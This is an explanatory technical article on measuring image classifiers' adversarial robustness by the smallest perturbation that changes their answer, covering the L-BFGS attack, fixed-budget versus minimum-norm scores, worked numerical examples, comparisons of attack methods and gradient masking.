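# Measuring robustness by the smallest adversarial perturbation: the L-BFGS benchmark, its cost, its reproducibility and the question of true mistakes

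## What does a smallest-perturbation benchmark measure, and what is it an alternative to?

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, one label from a fixed list. Its adversarial robustness is its ability to keep giving the right answer when someone has deliberately altered the input to make it fail. In 2013 researchers found that neural networks that scored very well on ordinary test images mislabeled copies of such images with changes too faint for a person to notice. Two kinds of benchmark are commonly used to measure this weakness. A fixed-budget benchmark sets a maximum size for the change and reports how often the classifier still answers correctly. A minimum-norm benchmark sets no maximum and records, for each test input, the size of the smallest change that a search can find that alters the classifier's answer. The score is some average of those sizes.

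### Inputs, gradients and norms

A neural network receives an image as a list of numbers. A grey-scale picture has one brightness value per pixel, usually between 0 and 1. Each handwritten digit in MNIST, a standard test collection, has 784 pixels, so it is a point in 784-dimensional space. The network computes a score for each class, and a last step called softmax converts the scores into positive numbers that sum to 1, which people treat as probabilities. The network's answer is the class with the highest probability.

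Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce a loss, a number that is high when the network gives the correct class little probability and close to zero when it gives that class nearly all of it. To do this, it uses the gradient, which lists how fast the loss rises or falls as each weight changes. A single backward pass through the network can also compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which shows the direction in which a small change to each pixel increases the loss.

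An adversarial perturbation is a deliberately chosen change to an input that changes the model's answer. It can cause more errors than much larger random noise. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) covered MNIST digits with random noise so heavy that the digits were hardly readable, and the classifier still got 51% of them right. Perturbations about a sixteenth as large, which an optimiser had fitted to that network, reduced its accuracy to zero.

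"As large" needs a rule for measuring size, which mathematicians call a norm. Write r for the perturbation and r₁, r₂ and so on for the changes to the individual values. The literature uses four:

- L1 is the summed change, |r₁| + |r₂| + …
- L2 is the Euclidean length, √(r₁² + r₂² + …).
- L-infinity is the largest single change, max |rᵢ|.
- L0 is the number of values that changed at all. (Strictly speaking it is not a norm, but everyone treats it as one.)

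The choice of norm affects which perturbations count as small. A faint haze over the whole picture is small in L-infinity but as large as possible in L0, while the reverse is true of flipping a few pixels from black to white. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, built attacks for L0, L2 and L-infinity but declined to say which norm is best, because they thought none matches human perception perfectly.

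### Accuracy at a fixed budget

Let x be a test input, y its correct label, C(x) the classifier's answer and J the loss. The budget is a number ε (epsilon). Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, write the attacker's task as

find the x′ that maximises J(x′, y), subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

and the score as the share of the N test inputs on which the classifier is still right afterwards:

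robust accuracy at ε = (1/N) × (number of inputs i with C(x′ᵢ) = yᵢ).

A very cheap way to attempt the maximisation came from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Their fast gradient sign method takes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, throws away everything except the signs, and moves every pixel by exactly ε in the direction that raises the loss:

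r = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y)).

The attack takes one backward pass. If the loss were linear in the input, no other perturbation within the L-infinity budget could increase it more. The paper argued that real networks are close enough to linear for the attack to work on them too. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, the step shifts the output by εmn, which grows with the number of pixels even though no pixel changes by more than ε.

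The numbers in that paper are early examples of a fixed-budget score. At ε = 0.25 on MNIST, a shallow softmax classifier got 99.9% of the perturbed digits wrong, and a maxout network (a type of deep network) got 89.4% wrong. Training a maxout network on both clean and perturbed digits reduced its error under the same kind of attack to 17.9%. The budget of 0.25 was a judgement call. MNIST pixels are nearly all either ink or no ink, so a shift of 0.25 leaves the digit legible, and Goodfellow and colleagues note that people read such images without difficulty.

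Later evaluations mostly replace the single step with many small ones that stay inside the same budget, because one step can miss a perturbation that a longer search finds. The definition of the score stays the same.

### The size of the smallest change

A year before the sign method, Szegedy and colleagues had posed the problem the other way round. For an image x with m pixels and a chosen wrong label l, they looked for the perturbation r that

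minimises ‖r‖₂, subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ.

Here f is the classifier, and the last condition keeps every pixel within the legal brightness range. Solving this for every wrong label and keeping the shortest r would give the smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's answer. An exact solution is hard to compute, so they approximated it with L-BFGS, an optimiser that estimates a function's curvature from its recent gradients. Goodfellow (2018) credits Battista Biggio and colleagues with publishing gradient-based attacks on classifiers earlier in 2013 and describes the two lines of work as concurrent.

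Szegedy and colleagues reported the average smallest distortion for six MNIST classifiers, measured as root-mean-square change per pixel. A network with two hidden layers misclassified 1.64% of the test digits and had an average distortion of 0.058. A linear classifier that they had weakened with extremely strong weight decay (a penalty on large weights) misclassified 20% and had an average of 0.14. The linear classifier was much less accurate but more than twice as robust by this measure, which is a good reason to treat robustness and ordinary accuracy separately. Multiplying the averages by 28, the square root of the number of pixels in an image (784), gives L2 lengths of about 1.6 and 3.9.

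There are several ways to summarize the distances in one number. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a comparison of more than a hundred attack implementations, lists the mean and the median as the usual choices for minimum-norm attacks. *DeepFool* (2015) divides each smallest L2 distance by the L2 length of the input and then averages, so the result is a relative size.

### A model with two inputs

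A model small enough to solve by hand makes the difference between the scores concrete. Let it take two numbers and give the answer "positive" whenever

g(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 3.2

is above 0, and "negative" otherwise. The test input is x = (0.8, 0.7), whose correct label is "positive". Then g = 2.4 + 2.8 − 3.2 = 2, and the model is right. An attacker has to bring g down by 2.

Under L-infinity, each input may move by up to ε, and moving both down by ε lowers g by 3ε + 4ε = 7ε, so the smallest sufficient ε is 2/7, or about 0.286. Under L1, the size is the total change across both inputs, so the attacker should change only x₂, which lowers g by 4 per unit. The smallest size is then 2/4 = 0.5. Under L2, the shortest path is perpendicular to the line where g = 0, and g falls by √(3² + 4²) = 5 per unit of distance along it, so the smallest size is 2/5 = 0.4. Under L0, the size is the number of inputs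 changed, and changing one is enough, so the smallest size is 1.

These are different perturbations, and each is the shortest only by its own rule:

| Perturbation | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, −0.5) | **0.5** | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (−0.24, −0.32) | 0.56 | **0.4** | 0.32 |
| (−0.286, −0.286) | 0.571 | 0.404 | **0.286** |

The fixed-budget version of this example uses the fast gradient sign method. The loss rises as g falls, so the signs of its gradient are (−1, −1). With ε = 0.25, the input becomes (0.55, 0.45), g is 0.25, and the model is still right. With ε = 0.3, it becomes (0.5, 0.4), g is −0.1, and the model is wrong. A fixed-budget benchmark therefore counts this input as a success for the model at 0.25 and a failure at 0.3, while the minimum-norm benchmark records 0.286.

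The sign step is exact for this model, so its failure at 0.25 proves that no perturbation of that L-infinity size works. Attacks on deep networks have no such guarantee. An attack may fail only because it is weak, and the perturbation that a search finds may not be the smallest one. Carlini and Wagner therefore describe attacks as giving an upper bound on robustness, because the true smallest perturbation is no larger than the one found and may be much smaller. Accuracy at a fixed budget can also overstate robustness, since a better attack can only lower that accuracy.

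### The curve that contains both scores

Suppose a search has returned a distance dᵢ for every test input. For any budget ε, an attacker with that budget succeeds on the inputs whose distance is at most ε. Robust accuracy at every budget then follows by counting:

ρ(ε) = 1 − (1/N) × (number of inputs i with dᵢ ≤ ε).

The robustness–perturbation curve plots a model's accuracy under attack against the perturbation budget ε. It starts at the model's ordinary accuracy when ε = 0 and falls as the budget grows. A fixed-budget benchmark reports the accuracy at one chosen ε.

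Take the two-input model again, with four test inputs that should all get the answer "positive":

| Input | g(x) | Smallest L-infinity distance |
|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.3) | −1.4 | 0 (already wrong) |
| (0.5, 0.6) | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| (0.6, 0.7) | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| (0.8, 0.7) | 2 | 0.286 |

Robust accuracy is 75% for budgets below 0.1, 50% from there up to 0.2, 25% up to 0.286 and zero beyond. The mean distance is 0.146, which equals the area under the curve of robust accuracy against budget (0.075 + 0.05 + 0.021). This equality holds for any set of non-negative distances when the curve shows the share of them that exceeds each value. The median distance is the budget at which half the attacks succeed. Both benchmarks therefore summarise the same curve, and the dispute over which summary is better is about what each leaves out.

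The mean distance depends on how inputs that the model already gets wrong are counted. The table counts the one such input as distance 0, which fits a curve that starts at ordinary accuracy. Dong and colleagues define the success rate of an untargeted attack, one that accepts any wrong label, over only the inputs that the model originally classified correctly. Applying that rule to the distances here raises the mean from 0.146 to 0.195, with no change in the model.

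The two kinds of attack also produce the curve differently. Dong and colleagues explain that a minimum-norm attack needs only one run per input, after which the curve can be computed by counting. With a fixed-budget attack, they had to run a binary search on ε for each input to find the smallest budget at which the attack succeeds.

### Three reasons for doubt

A smallest-perturbation attack needs one run per input, but that run can be long. The L-BFGS search solves an optimisation problem several times for each image, whereas the sign method needs a single backward pass. Goodfellow and colleagues gave the amount of computation as one reason why there had been no extensive experiments with training on adversarial examples before theirs. Computation is usually measured in queries, each of which is one forward or backward pass through the model. Cinà and colleagues allowed each attack in their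 comparison up to 2,000 queries per input.

The score is an upper bound that depends on the search, so two groups can also get different scores for the same model. Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2018), in *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*, point out that without shared attack code, a good result may come from a robust model or from a weak implementation of the attack. Shared code has not solved the problem. Cinà and colleagues found that different implementations of the same attack gave significantly different results, and that some contained programming errors.

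The smallest perturbation that changes a model's answer may not always produce a mistake. Szegedy and colleagues assumed, reasonably, that imperceptibly tiny changes do not normally alter what an image shows. But a minimum-norm search does not limit the size of the perturbation, and on a robust model the smallest one that flips the answer may be big enough to turn one digit into another, in which case the new answer could be correct. In the lecture *Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Training*, Goodfellow (2016) showed three perturbations that all had an L2 length of 3.96. One changed the true class of the image, a random one did not, and the third left an image that belonged to no class. On the slide, he calls 3.96 small and gives 7 as the typical size, which is the L2 length of a sign step of 0.25 on a 784-pixel image. If the slide does show MNIST digits, as that figure suggests, then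 3.96 is almost exactly the average smallest perturbation for the crippled linear classifier from 2013. This does not show that the 2013 perturbations changed the true class, since direction matters as well as length, but their length alone cannot rule it out.

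## How does the L-BFGS search work?

Szegedy and colleagues computed the distances they published in 2013 using two nested searches. The inner search uses L-BFGS to look for a good perturbation with a fixed constant c. The outer search tries different values of c and keeps the shortest perturbation that works. Their one-sentence description of the outer search, read literally, moves c in the wrong direction.

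### From a hard constraint to a penalty

In the original problem, it is easy to minimise the length of r and keep every pixel in range, but hard to make f(x + r) equal the chosen wrong label l. The classifier f returns one label from a fixed list, so its value is constant over large regions and jumps at the borders between them. A gradient-based optimiser starting at x therefore has no information about which direction leads to l. Carlini and Wagner give much the same reason for avoiding this constraint, which they call highly non-linear.

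Choosing the target label l in advance removes one source of non-convexity. (In a convex problem, a solution that no small change can improve is the best one overall.) Tabacof and Valle (2015), in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, showed that without a target label the problem is non-convex even for a linear classifier. The inputs that a linear classifier labels l form one flat-sided region with a single point nearest to x, but the inputs with any of the wrong labels can lie on several sides of x, and each side has its own nearest point. With l fixed, finding the smallest perturbation overall takes a separate search for every wrong label, which means nine searches for a digit and 999 for a photograph from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes. Tabacof and Valle thought this would take too much computation on ImageNet and picked their target labels at random.

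To deal with the label constraint, Szegedy and colleagues replaced it with a penalty:

minimise c·|r| + loss(x + r, l), subject to x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ.

The loss is measured against the wrong label l, so it is high at the original image and falls as the model gets closer to predicting l. It changes smoothly, unlike the predicted label, and so has a useful gradient. The penalty weight c sets how much the loss must fall to justify a longer perturbation.

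The two-input model from the previous section shows what this does. Its input (0.8, 0.7) has g = 2, and the shortest L2 path to the border lowers g by 5 per unit of distance. If the model's probability for "negative" is 1/(1 + exp(g)), the loss for that label is log(1 + exp(g)). Moving sideways would add length without lowering the loss, so only the distance t along the shortest path matters, and the objective becomes

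c·t² + log(1 + exp(2 − 5t)).

The distance is squared here, as in Carlini and Wagner's restatement of the attack. Squaring makes it smooth at zero, where the unsquared distance has a kink, which suits a gradient-based optimiser.

At c = 1 the minimum lies at t ≈ 0.62. The attack succeeds, but the perturbation is about 55% longer than the 0.40 needed, because the loss keeps falling past the border. At t = 0.40 the model gives both answers a probability of one half. Continuing until "negative" has 75% reduces the loss by more than the extra distance adds to the penalty. The outer search removes this overshoot.

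### How L-BFGS uses old gradients

A gradient indicates which way is downhill but not how far to move. Newton's method uses curvature to determine how far to move. It fits a quadratic bowl to the function at the current point and jumps to the bottom. For an input with n values, the curvature is an n × n matrix of second derivatives (the Hessian), which takes a lot of computation and memory.

The BFGS method, named after Broyden, Fletcher, Goldfarb and Shanno, estimates the curvature from gradients that it has already computed. After each step it records a pair:

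- s, the change in position
- y, the change in the gradient over that step.

In one dimension the estimated curvature is y/s. For the objective above with c = 1, the slope is −4.404 at t = 0 and −0.888 at t = 0.5, so s = 0.5, y = 3.516 and the curvature is about 7.03. Dividing the remaining slope by this number gives a step of 0.126, to t = 0.626, which is within 0.005 of the true minimum at 0.621. This calculation uses two gradients and no second derivative.

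With many inputs, BFGS combines the pairs into an n × n matrix. The "L" in L-BFGS stands for limited memory, and it means that the method never builds that matrix. Liu and Nocedal, in *On the Limited Memory BFGS Method for Large Scale Optimization*, keep only a fixed number of recent pairs and delete the oldest whenever a new one arrives. Chen (2025), in *Lecture 23*, gives the usual range as 3 to 20 pairs and sets out how to get a step from them with two short loops:

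1. Set q to the current gradient. For each pair, from newest to oldest, compute a = (s·q)/(s·y) and subtract a·y from q.
2. Multiply q by (s·y)/(y·y), taken from the newest pair, and call the result p. This sets a sensible overall scale.
3. For each pair, from oldest to newest, compute b = (y·p)/(s·y) and add (a − b)·s to p, using the a that the same pair had in the first loop.

The search then moves in the direction −p. Liu and Nocedal always try the full step first. They accept it if the function has dropped enough relative to the step's length and its slope in that direction has flattened enough. Otherwise, they look for a better step length.

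L-BFGS saves a lot of memory on images. OverFeat, an ImageNet classifier that Tabacof and Valle attacked, takes 146,523 input values. A full curvature matrix for it would have about 21.5 billion entries, while the 15 pairs they kept amount to 4.4 million numbers. The search converges more slowly near the end, however, because a few recent pairs approximate the curvature less accurately than the full history does.

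### Keeping pixels in range

Plain L-BFGS doesn't enforce limits on pixel values, so it can push them below 0 or above 1. L-BFGS-B, described by Byrd, Lu and Nocedal in *A Limited-Memory Algorithm for Bound-Constrained Optimization*, enforces the limits at every step. It starts in the downhill direction and holds each pixel that reaches 0 or 1 at that value while the others keep changing, so the path bends each time a pixel stops. The algorithm follows this path to the first local minimum of its quadratic approximation of the objective. It then fixes the pixels that have reached a limit, minimises the approximation over the remaining ones, and shortens the move if any of those would leave the range. Finally, it searches along the straight line from the old image to the new one, where every point is within the limits because both ends are.

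In the two-input model, the limits start to matter when c is small. At c = 0.1, the minimum without limits would be at about (0.18, −0.12), where the second input is negative. If both inputs have to stay between 0 and 1, the second stops at 0 and the first moves further to compensate, which puts the minimum at about (0.07, 0). Limits matter far more on MNIST, because most of each picture is background at exactly 0, and those pixels start on a limit and can only get brighter.

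The bottom of the bowl lies in a downhill direction only if the bowl curves upwards. Byrd and colleagues therefore discard any pair for which s·y is not clearly positive, which happens when the function curved downwards between two points. This keeps every step pointed downhill, but it also makes the optimiser ignore downward curvature, which can be common in the loss of a neural network.

### Which way c has to move

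Running the inner search on the two-input model at several values of c gives the following:

| c | Distance t at the minimum | Probability of "negative" | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 85% | succeeds |
| 1 | 0.62 | 75% | succeeds |
| 2 | 0.49 | 61% | succeeds |
| 3 | 0.41 | 51% | succeeds |
| 3.125 | 0.40 | 50% | succeeds, just |
| 4 | 0.35 | 44% | fails |
| 10 | 0.19 | 26% | fails |

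A larger c penalizes distance more heavily, so the perturbation shrinks. The best choice is the largest c at which the search still succeeds. Setting the slope of the objective to zero at t = 0.40 gives 2c × 0.40 = 5 × 0.5, so the limit is c = 3.125. With a larger c, the search stops before it reaches the border.

Szegedy and colleagues wrote that they used a line search to find "the minimum c > 0" for which the attack succeeds. This cannot be right when c multiplies the norm. Every c below 3.125 succeeds in the example, so there is no smallest one, and moving c towards zero makes the perturbation longer. They can hardly have searched this way, because the changes they found were too faint to see. Most likely the constant multiplied the loss in their code, or they wrote "minimum" where they meant "maximum".

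*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review of attacks and defences, repeats the mistake. It multiplies the norm by c and says to increase c until the attack succeeds. In the table's example, a search that follows this recipe from c = 4 never succeeds, while one that starts at c = 0.5 succeeds at once, but with a perturbation nearly twice as long as necessary.

Tabacof and Valle avoid the problem by multiplying the loss by their constant, C, as Carlini and Wagner do in their own attack. C is then equivalent to 1/c, and the goal is to find the *smallest* C that succeeds. Tabacof and Valle also describe the outer search in full. It begins with a small C and doubles it until an attack succeeds. It then repeatedly tries the midpoint between the highest C known to fail and the lowest known to succeed, and stops when the two are close enough. Each inner run starts from the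 previous perturbation to save time and is limited to 150 iterations.

In the two-input model the limit c = 3.125 corresponds to C = 0.32. Let the starting value and the stopping tolerance both be 0.03. The doubling phase tries 0.06, 0.12 and 0.24, which fail, and then 0.48, which succeeds with a distance of 0.481. The halving phase starts from the interval between 0 and 0.48:

| C | Attack | Distance |
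|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | fails | |
| 0.36 | succeeds | 0.424 |
| 0.30 | fails | |
| 0.33 | succeeds | 0.406 |
| 0.315 | fails | |

The search stops there after nine runs of L-BFGS and returns 0.406, 1.5% above the true minimum. One of those runs was wasted because the procedure resets its lower limit to 0 after the doubling phase and so tries 0.24 a second time.

### Why the method is exact only for convex losses

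Suppose an inner run finds the true minimum, r*, of the penalised objective. Any perturbation shorter than r* must have a higher loss, because otherwise its total objective would be lower than that of r*. So r* is the shortest perturbation that achieves a loss as low as its own. This holds for any model, including a neural network.

Szegedy and colleagues state that the method is exact when the loss is convex. Convexity ensures that the inner run finds the true minimum. Liu and Nocedal proved that L-BFGS converges on uniformly convex functions, whose curvature never drops below some positive number, and adding a squared length to a convex loss makes it uniformly convex. Convexity also makes the minimum change continuously with c, so the outer search can reach every level of loss. In a two-class model, the answer flips exactly when the loss for the target label falls to log 2, about 0.693,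 and the search can converge on that level.

With three or more classes the statement is slightly too strong, at least for the usual cross-entropy loss (minus the logarithm of the probability of l), because the loss at which l becomes the most probable class varies. A probability of 34% is enough if two other classes have 33% each, but l needs nearly 50% if only one other class has a substantial probability. Suppose the target class has a score of 0, the current class 1 − r₁ and a third class −1 − r₂. The target becomes the most probable class when r₁ reaches 1, so the shortest perturbation is (1, 0). But the loss also falls when the third class loses probability, so the penalty search increases r₂ as well. It reaches the border at about (1, 0.28), which has a length of 1.04 and is therefore 4% too long, even though the loss is convex.

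Neither of the guarantees that convexity gives holds for neural networks. An inner run can settle in a local minimum and miss a lower one elsewhere. Even an inner run that finds the lowest minimum may miss the perturbation that the outer search is looking for. For example, a two-class network's loss along some direction might stay at 1 up to a distance t = 0.3 from the image, then fall linearly to 0 at t = 0.5. The predicted class changes where the loss passes 0.693, at t ≈ 0.36. But the minimum of c·t² + loss is at t = 0.5 for every c below 4 and at t = 0 for every c above 4. No value of c leads to 0.36, so the search can report 0.5 at best. An optimiser that starts at the image would not even reach 0.5, because the loss is flat there and it would never move.

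The loss in real networks may be closer to convex than this. Carlini and Wagner followed straight lines from 1,000 test images to the adversarial versions that their own attack had found, on MNIST and on CIFAR-10 (a set of small colour photographs). The target class's score before softmax rose almost linearly along the way, with a correlation above 0.9. A loss built on nearly linear scores is nearly convex along such a line. But they tested only directions in which a gradient-based attack had already succeeded, so the result is weak evidence about shorter perturbations that the attack may have missed.

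### The first measurements

For MNIST, the root-mean-square measure that Szegedy and colleagues used is

distortion = √( Σ (x′ᵢ − xᵢ)² / n ), with n = 784 and brightness running from 0 to 1.

They then averaged the distortion needed to reduce a model's accuracy on its training images to zero. The last column below gives these averages as L2 lengths.

| Model | Test error | Average distortion | L2 length |
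|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, weight decay 0.0001 | 7.4% | 0.062 | 1.7 |
| Linear, weight decay 0.01 | 9.4% | 0.1 | 2.8 |
| Linear, weight decay 1 | 20% | 0.14 | 3.9 |
| Two hidden layers of 100 units | 1.64% | 0.058 | 1.6 |
| Two hidden layers of 200 units | 1.54% | 0.065 | 1.8 |
| Autoencoder with softmax on top | 1.9% | 0.086 | 2.4 |

(An autoencoder is a network trained to reproduce its input. Here it supplied the features for a simple classifier.)

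Among the linear models, more weight decay went with larger distances and more mistakes. The way of averaging probably did not cause the larger distances. An image that a model already gets wrong needs no distortion, so the 21.2% of training images that the most heavily decayed model misclassified should have lowered its average. Smaller weights alone do not explain the larger distances either, because halving every weight and threshold in a linear model leaves the borders between classes, and therefore the distances, unchanged. Heavy decay must have turned the borders, probably by making the model rely on coarse differences between the average shapes of the digits. These differences take more distortion to change and also separate the digits less well.

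Random Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per pixel caused no errors on the training images in either of the networks with two hidden layers, although it was larger than the perturbations that had reduced their accuracy to zero. Noise of 0.3 caused error rates of 5% and 4.3%. Most of the gap arises because random noise spreads its length over all 784 directions, while an optimiser puts the whole length into the direction of a nearby border. Noise of 0.3 on 784 pixels has an L2 length of about 8.4, but it moves the image only about 0.3 along any one direction, and the nearest border was about 1.6 away on average.

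Some perturbations fitted to one model also caused errors in others. Those for the network with 100-unit layers caused 6.6% errors in the network with 200-unit layers, and those for the 200-unit network caused 20.3% errors in the 100-unit one. On the linear model with the strongest weight decay, the perturbations for the 100-unit network produced 21.1% errors, which is no more than that model's ordinary error rate on training images. A minimum-norm benchmark therefore has to run the search afresh on each model, because perturbations borrowed from another model would make the new one look much more robust than it is.

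"Intriguing properties of neural networks" also reports an experiment with networks trained on separate halves of the MNIST training set. Test images perturbed to fool one network, with an average distortion of 0.062, caused 5.9% errors in a network of the same design trained on the other half. Enlarging the perturbations to 0.1 raised the error rate to 43%, while noise of the same size caused only 2.6% to 2.8% errors. The formula printed for the enlargement also contains an error. It sets the L2 length to 0.1, which would have shrunk these perturbations to about a seventeenth of their size. The reported figures make sense only if 0.1 is the root-mean-square change.

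The ImageNet evidence was more limited. On AlexNet, a well-known image classifier from 2012, the average distortion was 0.006508, based on 64 images. If brightness again runs from 0 to 1, that is less than two of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file, and about a ninth of the smallest MNIST average. This ratio doesn't measure relative fragility, because the formula divides by the number of values in the image, and a 224 × 224 colour picture, AlexNet's standard input, has 150,528. On the same brightness scale, the L2 length of the average AlexNet perturbation is about 2.5, which is longer than the 1.6 for the 100-unit MNIST network.

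## How close does the search come to the smallest perturbation?

A minimum-norm score is only an upper bound on the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation. A search that stops early or moves in the wrong direction therefore makes a model look more robust than it is, and the error can't be detected from the search's output.

A network with one input and one hidden unit is enough to show this. The hidden unit is a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. The model answers "positive" as long as

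g(x) = 2 − x − 6·max(0, −x − 0.5)

is above 0. At the test input, x = 0, g is 2 and falls towards the right, so an attack that follows the gradient moves right until g reaches 0 at x = 2. To the left, g first rises to 2.5 at x = −0.5. There the hidden unit switches on, and g drops steeply to 0 at x = −1. The smallest perturbation has size 1, but the attack reports 2. The L-BFGS search makes the same mistake, because it also starts by going downhill.

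An attack gives only an upper bound on the smallest perturbation, here 2, so a lower bound needs a different argument. In this model g never changes by more than 5 per unit of distance, so no perturbation shorter than 2/5 = 0.4 can bring it from 2 to 0. The true minimum must therefore lie between 0.4 and 2.

### L-BFGS against linear programming

Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, compared the L-BFGS search with another method of estimating the smallest perturbation. They define the pointwise robustness of a model f at an input x* as

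ρ(f, x*) = the smallest ε at which some input within L-infinity distance ε of x* gets a different answer from x*.

This is the minimum-norm distance under L-infinity, except that it starts from the model's own answer and not from the correct label. Two statistics summarise it over a test set, given a threshold ε:

- Adversarial frequency is the share of inputs with ρ ≤ ε.
- Adversarial severity is the mean of ρ over those inputs only. A lower number is worse, because it means that the perturbations are smaller.

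Apart from inputs the model already gets wrong, the frequency is 1 minus the robust accuracy at ε. Bastani and colleagues set ε to 20 on the 0–255 brightness scale, or about 0.078 on a 0–1 scale.

Their own estimate of ρ relies on ReLU networks being piecewise linear. As long as no ReLU switches on or off, each class score is a linear function of the input. Finding the nearest input at which another class has the highest score is then a linear program, a type of problem that standard software solves exactly. They search only the inputs that keep every ReLU in the state it has at x*, and they target the second most probable class. In the one-unit model, this restricts the search to x ≥ −0.5 and returns 2, so the method also gives only an upper bound. Solving the program with all its constraints took more than two minutes per image. Starting with a few constraints and adding others only when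 a solution violated them reduced this to about 1.5 seconds, roughly the same as L-BFGS.

They tested both methods on LeNet, a small convolutional network that classified 99.08% of the MNIST test digits correctly. L-BFGS found a perturbation within the threshold for 1.32% of the digits, and the linear program found one for 7.15%. The fast gradient sign method, with a step of 20, found one for only one of the 10,000 digits. L-BFGS found one for about 130 digits, so the fast gradient sign result is low enough to suggest a fault in the code.

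Bastani and colleagues then continued training copies of LeNet on adversarial examples from one method or the other. After two rounds they measured each copy with both methods:

| Network | Accuracy | Frequency by L-BFGS | Frequency by linear program | Severity by L-BFGS | Severity by linear program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original LeNet | 99.08% | 1.32% | 7.15% | 11.9 | 12.4 |
| Tuned on L-BFGS examples | 99.15% | 0.99% | 6.97% | 10.9 | 12.4 |
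| Tuned on linear-program examples | 99.23% | 1.12% | 5.03% | 12.2 | 11.7 |

The network tuned on L-BFGS examples is the most robust of the three by L-BFGS frequency, with a quarter fewer vulnerable digits than the original. It barely improved when measured with the linear program, which found 697 vulnerable digits, down from about 715. Training had removed many of the perturbations that L-BFGS tends to find but left most of the others. The network tuned on linear-program examples improved by both measures, by 15% with L-BFGS and 30% with the linear program.

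The severity column is harder to interpret. By the linear program's measure, severity got worse in the last network (from 12.4 to 11.7) even though far fewer digits were vulnerable. One of the published reviews of *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* warned that severity can make a more robust network look less robust. Suppose the threshold is 20 and two inputs have distances of 5 and 19, which gives a severity of 12. If training raises the 19 to 21, that input drops out of the average and severity falls to 5. The reviewer suggested averaging over all inputs and counting those beyond the threshold as 0, but this has the same flaw (12 becomes 2.5). Counting them as 20 would fix it, since the average would rise from 12 to 12.5. That capped average is also the area under the robustness–perturbation curve up to the threshold.

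One reviewer also pointed out that smaller perturbations may exist outside the linear region, which is true and means that even 7.15% may be too low. Another objected that the paper still measured robustness with its own algorithm. This weakens the evidence for the 30% improvement, but not the finding about the network tuned on L-BFGS examples. The same reviewer asked why finding more adversarial examples should make an estimate less biased. The answer is that both estimates are upper bounds, so the smaller one is always closer to the minimum.

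The most serious objection was that nobody had checked whether the L-BFGS baseline reproduced the original search correctly. Bastani and colleagues describe that search as minimising the L-infinity norm, but Szegedy and colleagues minimised L2 length. The baseline ran on code from Tabacof and Valle. If that code also minimised L2, the comparison judged L-BFGS by a norm it did not minimise. For a linear model with 784 normally distributed weights, the shortest perturbation in L2 has an L-infinity size about 2.7 times the smallest possible. Much of the gap between 1.32% and 7.15% might therefore come from the choice of norm rather than a weakness in the optimiser. The result about tuning holds either way, since it only requires that the two methods find different perturbations.

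A reviewer also noted that the paper gives no L-BFGS figures for CIFAR-10. On that dataset, the linear program found perturbations within the threshold for 61.5% of test images, averaging only 2.82 brightness steps. Tuning reduced that share to 59.6%, and accuracy fell from 91.31% to 90.35%.

### Four attacks on the same networks

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, did not test L-BFGS, but they did run its close relative, the Carlini–Wagner attack, which also adds a penalty to a loss and searches over the constant. They compared it with DeepFool (a fast attack that stops at the first wrong answer), the Linear Region Attack, and their own FAB, which follows the border between classes back towards the original image. The networks included three MNIST classifiers, two of which had gone through adversarial training, meaning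 training on perturbed images that an attack keeps generating. The average L2 distances were:

| MNIST network | DeepFool | Carlini–Wagner | Linear Region | FAB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.13 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Adversarial training, L-infinity | 4.95 | 1.76 | 1.25 | 1.12 |
| Adversarial training, L2 | 3.10 | 2.35 | 2.25 | 2.24 |

On the ordinary network, the figures from all the attacks except DeepFool are within 1% of each other. On the L-infinity-trained network, the largest figure is more than four times the smallest. The ranking of the networks also depends on the attack used. The L-infinity-trained network is well ahead of the L2-trained one when measured with DeepFool, but has half its distance when measured with FAB. Compared with the ordinary network, the L-infinity-trained network's L2 distance is more than four times as large by DeepFool's figures and 12%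 larger by FAB's.

Robust accuracy varies with the attack in the same way. With an L2 budget of 2, the L-infinity-trained network kept 91.6% accuracy against DeepFool, 64.4% against Carlini–Wagner, 3.2% against the Linear Region Attack and 0.2% (one image out of 500) against FAB. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps inside a fixed budget, left accuracy at 57.8% even with 100 random starts. FAB's result also depended on restarts, since a single start left accuracy at 15.6%.

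The people who developed FAB also ran the comparison, which would normally be a reason for caution. It matters less here because a perturbation that changes the model's answer is valid whoever found it, and better tuning could only have reduced the other attacks' distances. Each attack's average covers only the images on which it succeeded, so the averages do not all describe exactly the same set. An attack that misses the minimum badly on one model can also come close on another. On the three CIFAR-10 networks in the study, Carlini–Wagner and FAB differed by no more than 0.01.

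### Gradient masking

Croce and Hein attribute the failures on the L-infinity-trained network to gradient masking, in which a model's gradients are useless to an attack even though small adversarial perturbations still exist. The masking may be deliberate or accidental. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) found that seven of the defences at ICLR 2018, a major machine-learning conference, relied on it.

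The scale of the class scores alone can cause masking. Multiplying every score by the same number greater than 1 leaves the true smallest perturbations unchanged, but it pushes the leading class's probability towards 1 and shrinks the gradient of the usual loss towards zero. If the number is large enough, the computer rounds the gradient to exactly zero and the attack doesn't move.

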